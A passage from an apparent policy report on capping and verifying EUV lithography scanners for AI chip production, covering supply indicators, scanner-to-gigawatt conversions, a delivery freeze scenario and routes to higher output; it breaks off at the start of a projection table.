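Electricity is easier to measure continuously. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) cites estimates from the consultancy TechInsights of up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year for an EUV scanner and 12.2 for a High-NA one, or average loads of about 1.2 and 1.4 megawatts. Pumps, cooling and electronics draw power even when the scanner is idle, so a yearly total mixes busy and idle hours, but detailed meter readings could separate them.

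Energy savings make that total an even less reliable guide to output. ASML says its EUV scanners use 57 per cent less energy per pass than in 2018, and it aims to cut another 30 to 40 per cent within five to ten years. In September 2025, TSMC began introducing a power-saving programme that it expects to cut each scanner's yearly consumption by 8 per cent. Taiwan News reports that the programme lowers peak power by 44 per cent. If half of a scanner's consumption rises in proportion to output and the other half is fixed, a fab that exposed 20 per cent more wafers would use 10 per cent more electricity to run its scanners. An 8 per cent saving would reduce that increase to about 1 per cent.

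### Pellicles, masks and resist

Heat from the light can damage or even tear a pellicle, the membrane that protects the mask. Fomenkov reports that pellicles ASML tested on an NXE:3400B at 250 watts had lost about half a per cent of their transmission after 3,000 wafers, and had lost no more by 10,000. SemiWiki cites a report that pellicles had to be replaced every three or four days, at over 10,000 dollars each, which made TSMC reluctant to use them. If each lasted 10,000 wafers, replacing them that often would imply that the scanner exposed about 2,900 wafers a day.

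Pellicle use has the advantage of tracking the number of wafers processed instead of hours run, and few companies make pellicles. Mary Bailey reports in *Mitsui Chemicals to set up mass-production facilities for CNT pellicles* that Mitsui planned to finish a plant in Japan in December 2025 with a capacity of 5,000 carbon-nanotube pellicles a year. If each pellicle lasted for 10,000 wafers, a year's production would cover 50 million wafer passes, about as many as 110 scanners would make in a year at the average 2021 rate. But pellicle lifetimes differ widely. *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024) reports TSMC's claim that its own pellicles last four times as long as commercial ones and yield 4.5 times the output. TSMC makes these pellicles itself, so no outside supplier has a record of them.

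Some fabs use no pellicles for some or all of their masks. This removes the indicator and also distorts the evidence from collectors. Light crosses a pellicle twice, on its way to the mask and back, so a membrane that transmits 88 per cent of the light on each crossing leaves only 77 per cent after both. With the pellicle in place, the source must fire about 30 per cent more pulses to give the wafer the same dose. A fab that stopped using pellicles could therefore expose many more wafers with the same collector wear.

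Mask purchases are a poor measure of output. One mask can print a few hundred wafers or many thousands, so purchases mainly follow the number of new chip designs. Inspection and cleaning records are more useful, because fabs without pellicles have to check their masks for particles regularly. In 2019, according to Fomenkov, about one particle landed on an unprotected mask for every 10,000 wafers. TSMC says it has since cut contamination to a tenth, so each fab would need its own conversion from inspection schedule to wafer output.

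The fab coats a wafer with fresh resist before every EUV pass, including passes that repeat a failed exposure, so resist use tracks the number of passes more directly than the use of any other material. Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu, hold about 90 per cent of the EUV resist market, and the average price is 1,800 dollars a gallon, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. Fabs do not publish how much resist they use per wafer, but an inspector could read the amount from the coating machine's settings. Estimating passes this way would fail if the fab deposited its resist as a vapour, as in the process from Lam Research, which SemiAnalysis describes as a challenger to the Japanese suppliers.

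### A worked estimate for one fab

This example uses an invented fab and the published collector figures for 2021. The fab has 20 scanners without pellicles, uses a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and declares 9.1 million EUV passes a year, the 2021 average for 20 scanners. Inspectors check the declared number against the collectors the fab returned and the resist it used, assuming 1 millilitre of resist per pass.

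| | Collectors | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Record for the year | 37 mirrors, each with 10 per cent less reflectivity | 9,100 litres |
| Conversion | 200 billion pulses per mirror, 820,000 per pass | 1 millilitre per pass |
| Estimated passes | 9.0 million | 9.1 million |
| Assumed error | ±29% | ±15% |
| Range | 6.4 to 11.6 million | 7.7 to 10.5 million |
| Record if the fab secretly makes 20% more passes | 44 mirrors | 10,900 litres |
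| Estimate and range in that case | 10.7 million (7.6 to 13.8) | 10.9 million (9.3 to 12.5) |

The error for the collectors combines 25 per cent for the rate of wear and 15 per cent for the dose. Because these are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares: √(25² + 15²) ≈ 29 per cent. The error for resist combines 10 per cent for the amount per wafer, 10 per cent for spillage and wafers coated but never exposed, and 5 per cent for changes in stock. All these percentages are assumptions, chosen so that the true value should fall within the range about 95 per cent of the time.

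The collector estimate alone would not reveal the hidden increase, because the declared 9.1 million passes lies well inside its range. The resist estimate alone would barely reveal it. If the inspectors average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one, the error shrinks to about 13 per cent and the estimate is 10.9 million passes, with a range of 9.4 to 12.3 million. The declared figure lies just outside that range, which would give them good reason to investigate but not enough evidence to accuse the fab of cheating. They would probably miss an increase of 10 per cent.

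Even this result depends on calibration. An inspector who applied the 2019 wear rate to the same 37 mirrors would conclude that the fab had made only 3 million passes. To calibrate the estimate, inspectors would first have to watch the fab for some months, counting its wafers and measuring how quickly its own parts wear, and repeat this after every major upgrade. The collector method is even less reliable for a single scanner, because it wears out fewer than two mirrors a year.

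The owner could also try to hide the increase by lowering the dose by a sixth, which would let the fab expose 20 per cent more wafers with the same number of pulses. Collector use would not reveal the extra wafers, but they would still need resist. To hide that, the fab would have to obtain 1,800 litres outside the declared deliveries or spread less on each wafer. A stockpile from before the agreement would not help for long, because resist spoils within months. Collectors and laser parts keep much longer, so the baseline declaration should include spares already in stock.

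### Which records to collect

| Indicator | Mainly tracks | Main suppliers | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector mirrors | Light pulses | ASML and its coating suppliers | Routine reports |
| EUV resist | Wafers exposed | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu | Routine reports |
| Electricity | Time on, partly light pulses | Power companies | Routine reports, with a meter on each scanner |
| Droplet generators | Time the source is ready | ASML | Audit |
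| Laser parts | Time on and light pulses | Trumpf | Audit of scanners declared idle |
| Pellicles | Wafers exposed | Mitsui Chemicals; TSMC for itself | Audit, where the fab uses them |
| Mask inspection and cleaning | Wafers exposed | Done by the fab | Audit |
| Hydrogen | Time on | Gas companies | Audit, with a meter on each scanner |
| Tin | Time the source is ready | Many metal dealers | Little |

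Collectors and resist are the best pair for routine reporting, because they measure different things and few companies supply them. ASML could report every collector it delivers and takes back, and the three Japanese companies could report their resist deliveries to each fab. This would require Japan to join the agreement, although its own fabs have few EUV scanners. Electricity meters would add a continuous record of when each machine was busy. eeNews Europe's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography* says TechInsights was tracking 31 fabs with EUV scanners, so the meters would be at a few dozen sites.

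Pellicles, mask records, droplet generators and laser parts are not worth reporting every quarter, because interpreting them takes too much knowledge of the particular fab. An auditor who already suspected a false figure could use them to test the owner's explanation. For instance, if a fab blamed high resist use on spillage, its masks should not have needed more frequent cleaning.

Orders for collectors, droplet generators, pellicles and EUV resist could also point to an undeclared machine, because these items have few uses outside EUV lithography. An order from a site with no registered scanner would need an explanation. Hydrogen, tin and electricity are much weaker clues, since many other factories use them in large amounts. A state that built its own scanner might also make its own collectors, but it would still need resist. Until it could make that too, its resist orders might reveal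 the machine.

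## Converting scanners into chip output and choosing what to cap

States that agree to a cap will want to know how many chips it allows. A count of scanners has to be converted first, and the conversion takes one line of arithmetic:

finished wafers per year = scanners × throughput × hours × availability ÷ EUV passes per wafer

A year has 8,760 hours, and availability is the share of them in which the scanner can work. The number of passes depends on the chip the fab is making.

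### One logic process and one memory process

Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists the NXE:3800E, ASML's current Low-NA model, at 220 wafers an hour or more. An availability of 90 per cent is a fair standard for volume production. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the High-NA machines were at 84 per cent in July 2026 and that ASML hoped to reach 90 by the end of the year. At 90 per cent availability, one NXE:3800E could make 220 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 1.73 million passes a year.

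A wafer of TSMC's 3-nanometre logic chips needs about 20 passes, while a wafer of DRAM, the memory that holds the data a processor is working on, needs about five. The DRAM figure is derived below from an estimate for AI chips.

- 3-nanometre logic: 1.73 million / 20 ≈ 87,000 wafers a year
- DRAM: 1.73 million / 5 ≈ 347,000 wafers a year

The number of EUV passes per wafer varies for both logic and DRAM. The website Live in the Future cites an estimate of about 25 passes for TSMC's first 3-nanometre version and about 19 for a cheaper one, which would give 69,000 and 91,000 wafers respectively. ASML told investors that DRAM makers are adding EUV layers with each generation, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

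A fab sometimes prints one layer with two EUV exposures, so a chip can need more EUV passes than it has EUV layers. TSMC does this once in its 5-nanometre process and several times at 3 nanometres, according to SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved*. Each exposure normally has its own mask, so passes can be counted by counting EUV masks.

### How many scanners a gigawatt of AI chips needs

The best-known estimate for AI chips comes from Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Dylan Patel measures data centres by the electricity they draw, as most of the AI industry does, and estimates how many wafers it takes to fill one gigawatt of capacity with Nvidia's Rubin accelerators.

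| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| 5-nanometre logic | 6,000 | about 12 | 0.07 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.83 million |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2.0 million |

Patel gave the wafer counts, the figure of 20 passes for 3-nanometre logic, and the total of roughly 2 million. The figure of 12 passes comes from the industry estimates for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and the DRAM figure is the remainder.

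He then assumed that a scanner exposes about 75 wafers an hour and works 90 per cent of the time. That makes 591,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt needs 3.4 scanners, which he rounded to 3.5. Those 3.5 scanners cost about 1.2 billion dollars, while the data centre they supply costs about 50 billion.

Memory accounts for two-fifths of the passes, so the result depends heavily on the number of passes per DRAM wafer, which Patel did not state. If that number were seven instead of five, a gigawatt would take 2.34 million passes and about four scanners.

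Patel's figure of 55,000 logic wafers per gigawatt is also hard to check. A wafer has room for about 60 chips of the largest size a Low-NA scanner can print in one exposure. If all of them worked, 55,000 wafers would yield 3.3 million chips, and a gigawatt would supply only about 300 watts to each. Nvidia's older H100, a single chip of nearly that size, can draw 700 watts. Patel's figure presumably includes central processors, network chips and many defective chips, but he gave no breakdown. If it is too high, a gigawatt needs fewer scanners, and any cap on scanners would allow more AI chips than his estimate implies.

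### Why Patel's scanners look so slow

Two million passes a year on 3.5 scanners is 571,000 per scanner, or 65 wafers an hour averaged over the whole year. An NXE:3800E running at its rated speed 90 per cent of the time would process 198 an hour. Other estimates and measurements vary just as widely.

| Basis | Wafers per hour, averaged round the clock |
|---|---|
| NXE:3800E at rated speed, 90 per cent available | 198 |
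| Live in the Future's estimate for the installed base | 160 |
| Best daily output reported in 2021 | 104 |
| Patel, 2026 | 65 |
| ASML's planning rule of 2018 | 62 |
| Measured average of all EUV scanners, spring 2021 | 52 |

Live in the Future also reports the planning rule that one scanner could handle a single layer for 45,000 new wafers a month. An estimate from SemiAnalysis, Patel's own firm, supports this. It put the capital cost of one EUV layer at about $350 million for every 100,000 wafers started per month. At $150 million per scanner, the early price Patel gives, $350 million would buy at most 2.3 scanners, so each would have to expose at least 59 wafers an hour.

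The most useful comparison for Patel's figure of 65 wafers an hour is the actual output ASML reported in 2021. Its scanners averaged 52 wafers an hour, or 39 to 46 per cent of their rated speeds of roughly 112 to 135. The fleet is faster now. If the 314 scanners consist of 95 NXE:3400 models, 130 NXE:3600Ds, 80 NXE:3800Es and nine High-NA machines, which fits the earlier estimates, their average rating is about 165. At the 2021 percentages, they would process 64 to 76 wafers an hour, so Patel's figure is believable, though at the low end.

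Part of the shortfall comes from the dose. Live in the Future notes that ASML's figure of 230 wafers an hour for an upgraded NXE:3800E applies at 30 mJ/cm². A higher dose slows the scanner, but fabs have a good reason to use one. At equal dose, EUV light delivers only a fourteenth as many photons as DUV light, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*, and when few photons arrive, chance variations in where they land cause defects. Raising the dose reduces those variations.

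The timings worked out earlier for the NXE:3400C give a rough estimate of how much a higher dose would slow an NXE:3800E. The NXE:3800E's light source is twice as strong, so exposure at 30 mJ/cm² should take about 8 of the 16 seconds it spends on each wafer. Doubling the dose would add 8 seconds and cut throughput from 220 wafers an hour to about 146. Cutting throughput to 75 would require a dose of around 145 mJ/cm², which is implausibly high for an average.

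The rest is probably time when a scanner is available but isn't processing saleable wafers. It may be waiting for wafers from another machine, changing masks, or running test wafers. New fabs take months to fill their scanners with work, and research centres never do. Availability still counts this time, so the formula gives an upper limit unless it also multiplies by the share of available time spent on saleable wafers.

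Together, these causes are large enough to explain the gap between rated and actual throughput. A fleet rated at 165 wafers an hour and available 90 per cent of the time could average 149. Doubling the dose would lower that by about a third, to 99. If the scanners then did productive work for only two-thirds of their available time, the average would fall to 65. The true combination could be quite different, since chipmakers don't publish their doses or idle time.

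An agreement would have to settle how many passes a scanner can make in a year, because that affects how much AI capacity each scanner can support. Live in the Future estimates 1.4 million. At that rate, a gigawatt needs only 1.4 scanners, so the same fleet could supply almost two and a half times as much AI capacity as Patel thinks.

### The ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year

Patel used his estimate of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt of yearly chip output to work out the most AI capacity that EUV scanners could supply by 2030. He started with the 250 to 300 machines already in use and added about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, with additions rising to 100 a year by 2030. That makes roughly 700 scanners, enough for 200 gigawatts of new chips a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by then, about a quarter of that total.

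Patel's estimate depends most on the assumption that every scanner prints only AI chips and their memory, though he added "which it's not". If half the capacity went to phones, computers and other products, the ceiling would be 100 gigawatts. He also counted scanners delivered during 2030 as if they had worked all year. Leaving out the last 100 scanners would lower his original estimate to about 170 gigawatts.

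His delivery figures already look low. In July 2026 ASML said that it would raise its Low-NA capacity, then around 65 machines a year, by 30 per cent in 2027, and that it was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. An analyst quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* puts this at 85 machines in 2027 and about 110 in 2028. If ASML then stayed at 110 a year and nobody retired a scanner, the 314 would grow to about 765 by the end of 2030, enough for nearly 220 gigawatts. In October ASML's chief executive said that the two increases "will not allow us to meet our customer demand" (*Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that customers are eager to secure places in the queue for 2030.

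For simplicity, Patel also ignored improvements in throughput. ASML will introduce the NXE:3800F, rated at 260 wafers an hour, in small quantities in 2027 and larger ones from 2028. If 330 of the 765 scanners were this model and the other new ones were rated at 230, the average rating would rise from 165 to about 216. With the same gap between rated and actual speed, the ceiling would be about 285 gigawatts.

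All these figures assume that a gigawatt of AI chips will still take 2 million passes in 2030, and that nothing else runs short first. Patel does expect scanners to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029, ahead of power and data centres. The 200 gigawatts is best read as a rough upper limit for a world that used all its EUV capacity for AI. The uncertainty in output per scanner alone gives it an error of at least a factor of two.

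### Scanners, rated throughput or passes

A cap could limit the number of scanners, the sum of their rated throughputs, or the EUV passes they make in a year. Suppose a fab replaces 20 NXE:3400Cs, each rated at 135 wafers an hour, with 20 NXE:3800Fs, raising its total rated throughput from 2,700 to 5,200 wafers an hour. A cap on the number of scanners would allow this. A throughput cap set at the old level would let the fab keep only ten of the new machines, while a cap on passes at the old level would let it keep all 20 but run them at about half their capacity.

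**The number of scanners** is by far the easiest unit to check, because an inspector only has to confirm that each machine exists and matches its entry in the register. But owners could raise output without breaking the cap by replacing slow scanners with faster ones. ASML told investors that its advanced customers would add about 30 per cent more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of new systems. The reason was the NXE:3800E, which raised throughput from 160 to 220 wafers an hour, according to Equibles. A cap on numbers would give owners even more reason to make such replacements and to upgrade existing scanners.

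A cap on **total rated throughput** would account for faster models and declared upgrades, since both use up part of the allowance. The parties would first have to agree on a test. Tom's Hardware lists the NXE:3800E at 195 wafers an hour, upgradable to 230, so the model name alone doesn't establish a scanner's throughput. It lists the High-NA EXE:5200B at 175 wafers an hour at a dose of 50 mJ/cm², which isn't comparable with a Low-NA rating at 30 mJ/cm². A High-NA scanner also prints only half the usual area per exposure, so a large chip needs two exposures stitched together, which lowers the rating to 135 wafers an hour.

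Inspectors could measure each scanner's throughput by timing a batch of test wafers at an agreed dose. An owner might hide a faster setting during the test, but the machine's counters would later show more wafers per hour than its rating. Regulators already set legal limits on throughput. Tom's Hardware reports that servicing restrictions bar ASML from raising the throughput of installed machines in China by more than 1 per cent.

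However, scanners currently process far fewer wafers than their rated throughput allows. If the fleet is rated at 165 wafers an hour and averages 65, owners could in theory more than double their output by cutting idle time and lowering doses, without changing the total rated throughput that the agreement caps. In practice they would gain less, because lower doses cause defects and some idle time is unavoidable.

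**EUV passes.** A limit on passes would cap the scanners' work directly, so fabs could not get round it by using faster scanners or running them for more hours. It would also be the most intrusive limit and the hardest to verify. Inspectors would need trusted counters on every scanner, and the checks against resist and collector mirrors are too imprecise to reveal a 10 per cent excess. The parties would also have to decide whether test wafers and repeated exposures count. Exempting test wafers would give fabs a reason to label saleable wafers as tests.

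A pass limit gives owners a reason to get more from each pass, for instance by using High-NA scanners. One High-NA exposure can print a layer that takes two Low-NA exposures, so a fair limit would have to count High-NA passes more heavily. Because the limit doesn't restrict idle machines, a state could accumulate scanners legally, leave the agreement and raise its output immediately.

| Unit | Ease of checking | Main way round it | Closeness to AI computing power |
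|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scanners | Easy: visits and serial numbers | Faster models and upgrades | Loose |
| Total rated throughput | Moderate: register plus a timed test | Running the scanners harder | Closer |
| EUV passes | Hard: trusted counters and material records | False counts, fewer passes per wafer | Closest, but still indirect |

Even a perfect count of EUV passes would not directly measure AI computing power, because it would not show how many wafers became AI chips, how many of those chips worked or how good their design was. Design can make a large difference. Patel says that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips belong to the same process node, yet Blackwell is about 20 times as fast at serving certain large models at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second. Much of that gain comes from better networking between chips, which needs few or no extra EUV passes.

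Total rated throughput is probably the best unit to cap first. Capping it closes the most obvious loophole in a cap on the number of machines and, unlike a pass limit, stops states from building up a large idle reserve. The parties could record passes from the start without limiting them. After two or three years they would know how heavily owners use their scanners, and could add a limit on passes if owners were using spare capacity to expand production.

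### A freeze at 314 scanners

The simplest cap is a freeze on deliveries. If ASML delivered no more scanners, the 314 now in operation would make about 179 million passes a year at Patel's rate of 571,000 each. That is enough for 90 gigawatts of AI chips if the scanners print nothing else.

EUV scanners also print chips for other uses, so a more realistic estimate counts only the share of the fleet that makes AI chips. Patel expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, the chips for it would occupy 70 scanners, or 22 per cent of the fleet of 314. If the worldwide share is rounded to a quarter, AI chip production under the freeze is 314 / 4 / 3.5 ≈ 22 gigawatts a year.

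The table compares this with a scenario in which ASML delivers 85 scanners in the first year and 110 in each of the next four, and new scanners start producing the year after delivery. AI's share stays at a quarter in both cases. The starting stock of AI chips is assumed to be 40 gigawatts. Chips last five years, the period Patel uses for depreciation, so a fifth of the original stock retires each year.

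| Year | New AI chips, freeze | New AI chips, no freeze | Stock, freeze | Stock, no freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 GW | 22 GW | 54 GW | 54 GW |
| 2 | 22 GW | 29 GW | 69 GW | 75 GW |
| 3 | 22 GW | 36 GW | 83 GW | 103 GW |
| 4 | 22 GW | 44 GW | 98 GW | 140 GW |
| 5 | 22 GW | 52 GW | 112 GW | 184 GW |

The freeze holds yearly production steady, but the stock of chips still almost triples in five years because fabs make far more chips each year than wear out. Compared with no freeze, the stock is the same size in the first year, only 8 per cent smaller in the second, and 39 per cent smaller by the fifth. A government that expected dangerous AI systems within two years would gain very little from a freeze alone.

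From the sixth year, the stock under the freeze stays at 112 gigawatts because each year's production only replaces the chips made five years earlier. Computing power would still rise. If new chips did twice as much work per watt every two years, a gigawatt of new chips would do 5.7 times as much work as the five-year-old gigawatt it replaced.

A freeze on deliveries would keep production flat only if owners left the scanners' speed and workload unchanged. At 104 wafers an hour, the best daily output of 2021, the same 314 machines would make 60 per cent more passes. The freeze would not stop ASML from upgrading the machines or chipmakers from giving AI more than a quarter of their EUV capacity.

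A freeze would also give owners more reason to keep old chips running. Patel says a shortage of new chips has already made old ones more valuable. He has seen AI laboratories sign two- to three-year contracts for the H100 at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost only about $1.40 an hour to provide over five years. If owners kept chips for eight years instead of five, the stock would keep growing for three more years and level off at about 180 gigawatts.

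## How output can grow without new scanners

Chipmakers can get more AI computing power from a frozen fleet of 314 scanners by running the machines faster, wasting less machine time, producing fewer defective chips, giving AI chips a larger share of production, and designing chips that do more computation per wafer. Some of these gains require ASML's help, which it already sells on a large scale.

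### Upgrades

Early NXE:3800E scanners exposed 195 wafers an hour. The rating later rose to 220, and in 2026 ASML raised it to 230, 18 per cent above the original figure (ASML, 2026). Some upgrades replace hardware, such as parts of the light source. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in a July interview that much of the upgrade business is now led by software, which takes little machine time and raises output at once (ASML, 2026). According to StatementDog's summary of that month's investor call, upgrades are available for every EUV and immersion model.

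ASML reports revenue from upgrades together with servicing, and from EUV together with DUV, so nobody outside the company knows how much of it pays for extra EUV throughput. The combined revenue was 8.2 billion euros in 2025, up 26 per cent, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. It was 2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.8 billion in the second. ASML forecast 2.9 billion for the third quarter, and Shilov reports that the result was about 400 million higher, largely because of productivity upgrades. The nine-month total of roughly 8.6 billion euros exceeds the total for all of 2025 and would buy about 37 new Low-NA scanners.

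Demand for upgrades is high because new scanners are scarce, and the first phase of ASML's new site in Eindhoven will not be ready until 2029. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML plans to ease the shortage by upgrading existing machines and selling faster models.

The table gives rated throughput for ASML's main production models and its planned ones. Most of the figures come from the roadmap published by Tom's Hardware. High-NA scanners have two ratings, and the lower one applies to large chips that need two exposures stitched together.

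| Model | Date | Wafers per hour | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | by 2018 | 112 | Shipped |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | 135 | Shipped |
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 160 | Shipped |
| NXE:3800E | 2024 | 195, later 220 to 230 | Shipped |
| NXE:3800F | 2027–2028 | 260 | Planned |
| NXE:4200G | 2030–2031 | 300 | Planned |
| NXE:4200H | 2032–2033 | 330 | Planned |
| NXE:4600 | 2031 or later | 400 | Research |
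| EXE:5000 (High-NA) | 2023–2024 | 110 / 75 | Shipped |
| EXE:5200B (High-NA) | 2025–2026 | 175 / 135 | Shipped |
| EXE:5200C (High-NA) | 2027–2028 | 190 / 160 | Planned |
| EXE:5200D (High-NA) | 2029–2030 | 195 / 175 | Planned |
| EXE:5400E (High-NA) | 2032–2033 | 210 / 180 | Planned |
| EXE:5600 (High-NA) | 2032 or later | 250 | Research |

A freeze would keep all of the planned scanner models out of fabs, but their parts and software could still be used there if ASML adapted them for older machines.

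### Brighter light and more sensitive resists

In February 2026 ASML demonstrated a light source of 1,000 watts, up from about 600 in its latest production models. According to TechSpot, ASML's engineers doubled the rate of tin droplets and added a second laser pulse to shape each one. ASML expects the stronger source to bring throughput to 330 wafers an hour. Its managers gave the date for this as 2030 in the Reuters report carried by CGTN (2026) and as 2031 in ASML's own interview.

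Raising the source's power from 600 to 1,000 watts would cut an NXE:3800E's exposure time at 30 mJ/cm² from about 8 seconds a wafer to 5, which would bring throughput to about 275 wafers an hour. To reach 330, ASML would also have to cut the time spent moving the wafer by about a quarter. A fab that used twice the dose would gain proportionally more from the new source, going from 146 wafers an hour to 200, because its scanners spend more of their time exposing.

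An ASML engineer said that the 1,000 W source fits the company's existing hardware architecture, which makes a retrofit possible, but it is unclear whether the source will ever go into scanners that are already installed. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, reports that throughput could eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023), in *ASML Dilemma*, warned that running above 600 watts might damage the projection mirrors and masks faster than fabs could accept.

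Fabs can also get more light onto the wafer without changing the light source, by using pellicles that transmit more of it. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's current silicon-based pellicle transmits just over 90 per cent of the light and that carbon-nanotube pellicles transmit up to 97 per cent. Because light passes through the pellicle twice, about 81 per cent remains with the silicon-based pellicle and up to 94 per cent with a carbon-nanotube one, a gain of up to 16 per cent.

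A more sensitive resist needs less light. Suppose a fab runs an NXE:3800E at 60 mJ/cm² and finds a resist that works at 45 mJ/cm². Each wafer then takes 20.5 seconds instead of 24.6, so throughput rises by 20 per cent, and the fab only has to order a different chemical. But Patel and colleagues point out that the dose a layer needs rises steeply as its features shrink. A fab can therefore keep the gain if it stays with its present process, but may lose all of it if it keeps moving to finer ones.

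### Busier scanners, fewer passes and better yield

Higher availability can add little, since a scanner that is already available 90 per cent of the time could increase its output by at most 11 per cent. Owners could gain more by using the time when a scanner is able to work but has no saleable wafers to expose. An owner that raised productive use from two-thirds of the available time to 80 per cent would increase output by a fifth. ASML says its service and upgrade sales grew in 2025 partly because some customers were already using their machines more heavily.

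A fab can also redesign its process so that each wafer needs fewer EUV passes. TSMC's reported reduction from about 25 passes to 19 at 3 nanometres allows 32 per cent more wafers from the same number of passes. Software helps by adjusting the mask pattern to correct distortions in the image, which sometimes lets one exposure replace two. Fabs could also print some EUV layers by multipatterning on immersion scanners. For now, though, makers of both processors and memory are adding EUV layers with each generation.

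Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters most for large chips. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and any defect ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−A × D)

In the Poisson yield model, the share of chips that work is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. An AI processor of 8 square centimetres is close to the largest chip a Low-NA scanner can print. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of such chips would work. If the fab cut defects by 30 per cent, 57 per cent would work, giving 27 per cent more working chips from the same wafers. A phone chip of 1 square centimetre would gain only 3 per cent. The model exaggerates the benefit for AI processors, because chipmakers switch off faulty sections and sell the rest of the chip.

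### What High-NA adds

When lines are too fine for one Low-NA exposure, a fab splits the pattern between two or three masks, with neighbouring lines on different masks, and exposes the layer once with each. A High-NA scanner can replace this sequence with one exposure. ASML says customers have reported going from three EUV masks to one and from about 100 process steps to ten.

A Low-NA NXE:3800E rated at 230 wafers an hour completes only 115 an hour if the layer takes two exposures, and 77 if it takes three. A High-NA EXE:5200B completes 175, or 135 with stitching. High-NA's advantage is smaller than these ratings imply if the Low-NA scanner can use a lower dose. Patel and colleagues argued in 2023 that it can, because each of its exposures prints a coarser pattern. In their cost model, two Low-NA exposures remained cheaper than one High-NA exposure until about 2030. ASML's managers told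 investors in July 2026 that High-NA would become cheaper once the machines were as mature as Low-NA ones. TSMC has so far been sceptical and will not use High-NA in volume before 2030.

ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced on 15 July that Intel, the first chipmaker to use High-NA scanners in high-volume logic production, was making some of its Panther Lake laptop processors with them. The scanners print certain layers of Intel's 18A process at a fab in Oregon, with yields matching those from Low-NA scanners. Intel has qualified the same layers on both kinds of scanner, so the announcement shows that High-NA works in production, but ASML gave no figure for how many exposures it saves.

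The larger problem for AI is that High-NA scanners have half the exposure field, so a large AI processor must be stitched together from two exposures. Both generations use 6-inch square masks. Low-NA optics shrink the mask pattern fourfold in each direction, but High-NA optics shrink it eightfold in one direction, which reduces the field to 26 by 16.5 millimetres. The two exposures must align almost perfectly where they meet.

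On 7 September 2026 ASML and TSMC agreed to lead a move to masks of 6 by 12 inches, which would restore the full field. ASML (2026) plans a pilot line by 2031 and expects the scanners to be ready for production by 2033. ASML later announced that Samsung would join. In The Standard's *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*, ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, says that productivity would rise by 40 per cent "if we're going to pull it off as an industry". He did not say what he was comparing. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* puts the EXE:5200B at around 125 wafers an hour with stitching, slightly below the roadmap's figure, and 175 without. The increase from 125 to 175 is 40 per cent, so the gain may come from avoiding stitching and apply only to large chips. But the planned EXE:5600, due at about the same time, would be 43 per cent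 faster than an EXE:5200B even without stitching.

Larger masks would need new mask-making equipment, new storage and handling systems, and modified or redesigned scanners from ASML. They would come too late to affect a five-year projection. High-NA scanners would also matter little under a strict freeze, because ASML had booked only nine by June 2026. If each High-NA exposure replaced two or three Low-NA exposures, the nine would do the work of 11 to 21 NXE:3800Es, adding less than 4 per cent to the fleet. High-NA scanners would matter far more if the rule capped the number of scanners but let owners replace old ones with new ones.

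### More AI computing from the same wafers

The quickest way to increase AI chip production is to shift fab capacity from other chips. If AI's share of EUV capacity rises from a quarter to half, AI chip production doubles without any change to the scanners. Fabs can switch within months where both products use the same process, and AI customers currently pay enough to make switching worthwhile.

Better design gets more computing out of each chip, though the gain in raw speed is smaller than the marketing suggests. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and its successor, the B200, at about 2,250 trillion. But a B200 contains two chips, each roughly the size of the H100's and made by a very similar process, so each is only about 14 per cent faster than an H100.

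Shorter number formats have made a larger difference. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and a chip can multiply them faster if it stores each one in fewer bits. The B200 performs four times as many 4-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers also take up less memory, which reduces the need for DRAM wafers. But they are less precise, so developers must check that the model still works well, and numbers already cut to 4 bits can't be shortened much further.

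Packaging, the joining of several chips into one unit, can help in two ways, neither of which needs many more EUV passes. Placing memory closer to the processor means the processor spends less time waiting for data. Packaging also lets a designer replace one large chip with several small ones. With the defect rate used above, 82 per cent of 2-square-centimetre chips would work, compared with 45 per cent of 8-square-centimetre chips. The fab has to test the small chips before joining them, or one bad chip will spoil the whole package, and the connections take up some space.

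### A five-year projection

The projection starts from the earlier estimate that 314 scanners, with a quarter of their capacity devoted to AI, produce about 22 gigawatts of AI chips a year. The factors in the table are assumptions. Some follow from the examples above, but the figures for yield and for AI's future share are guesses.

| Source of growth | Low case | Factor | High case | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
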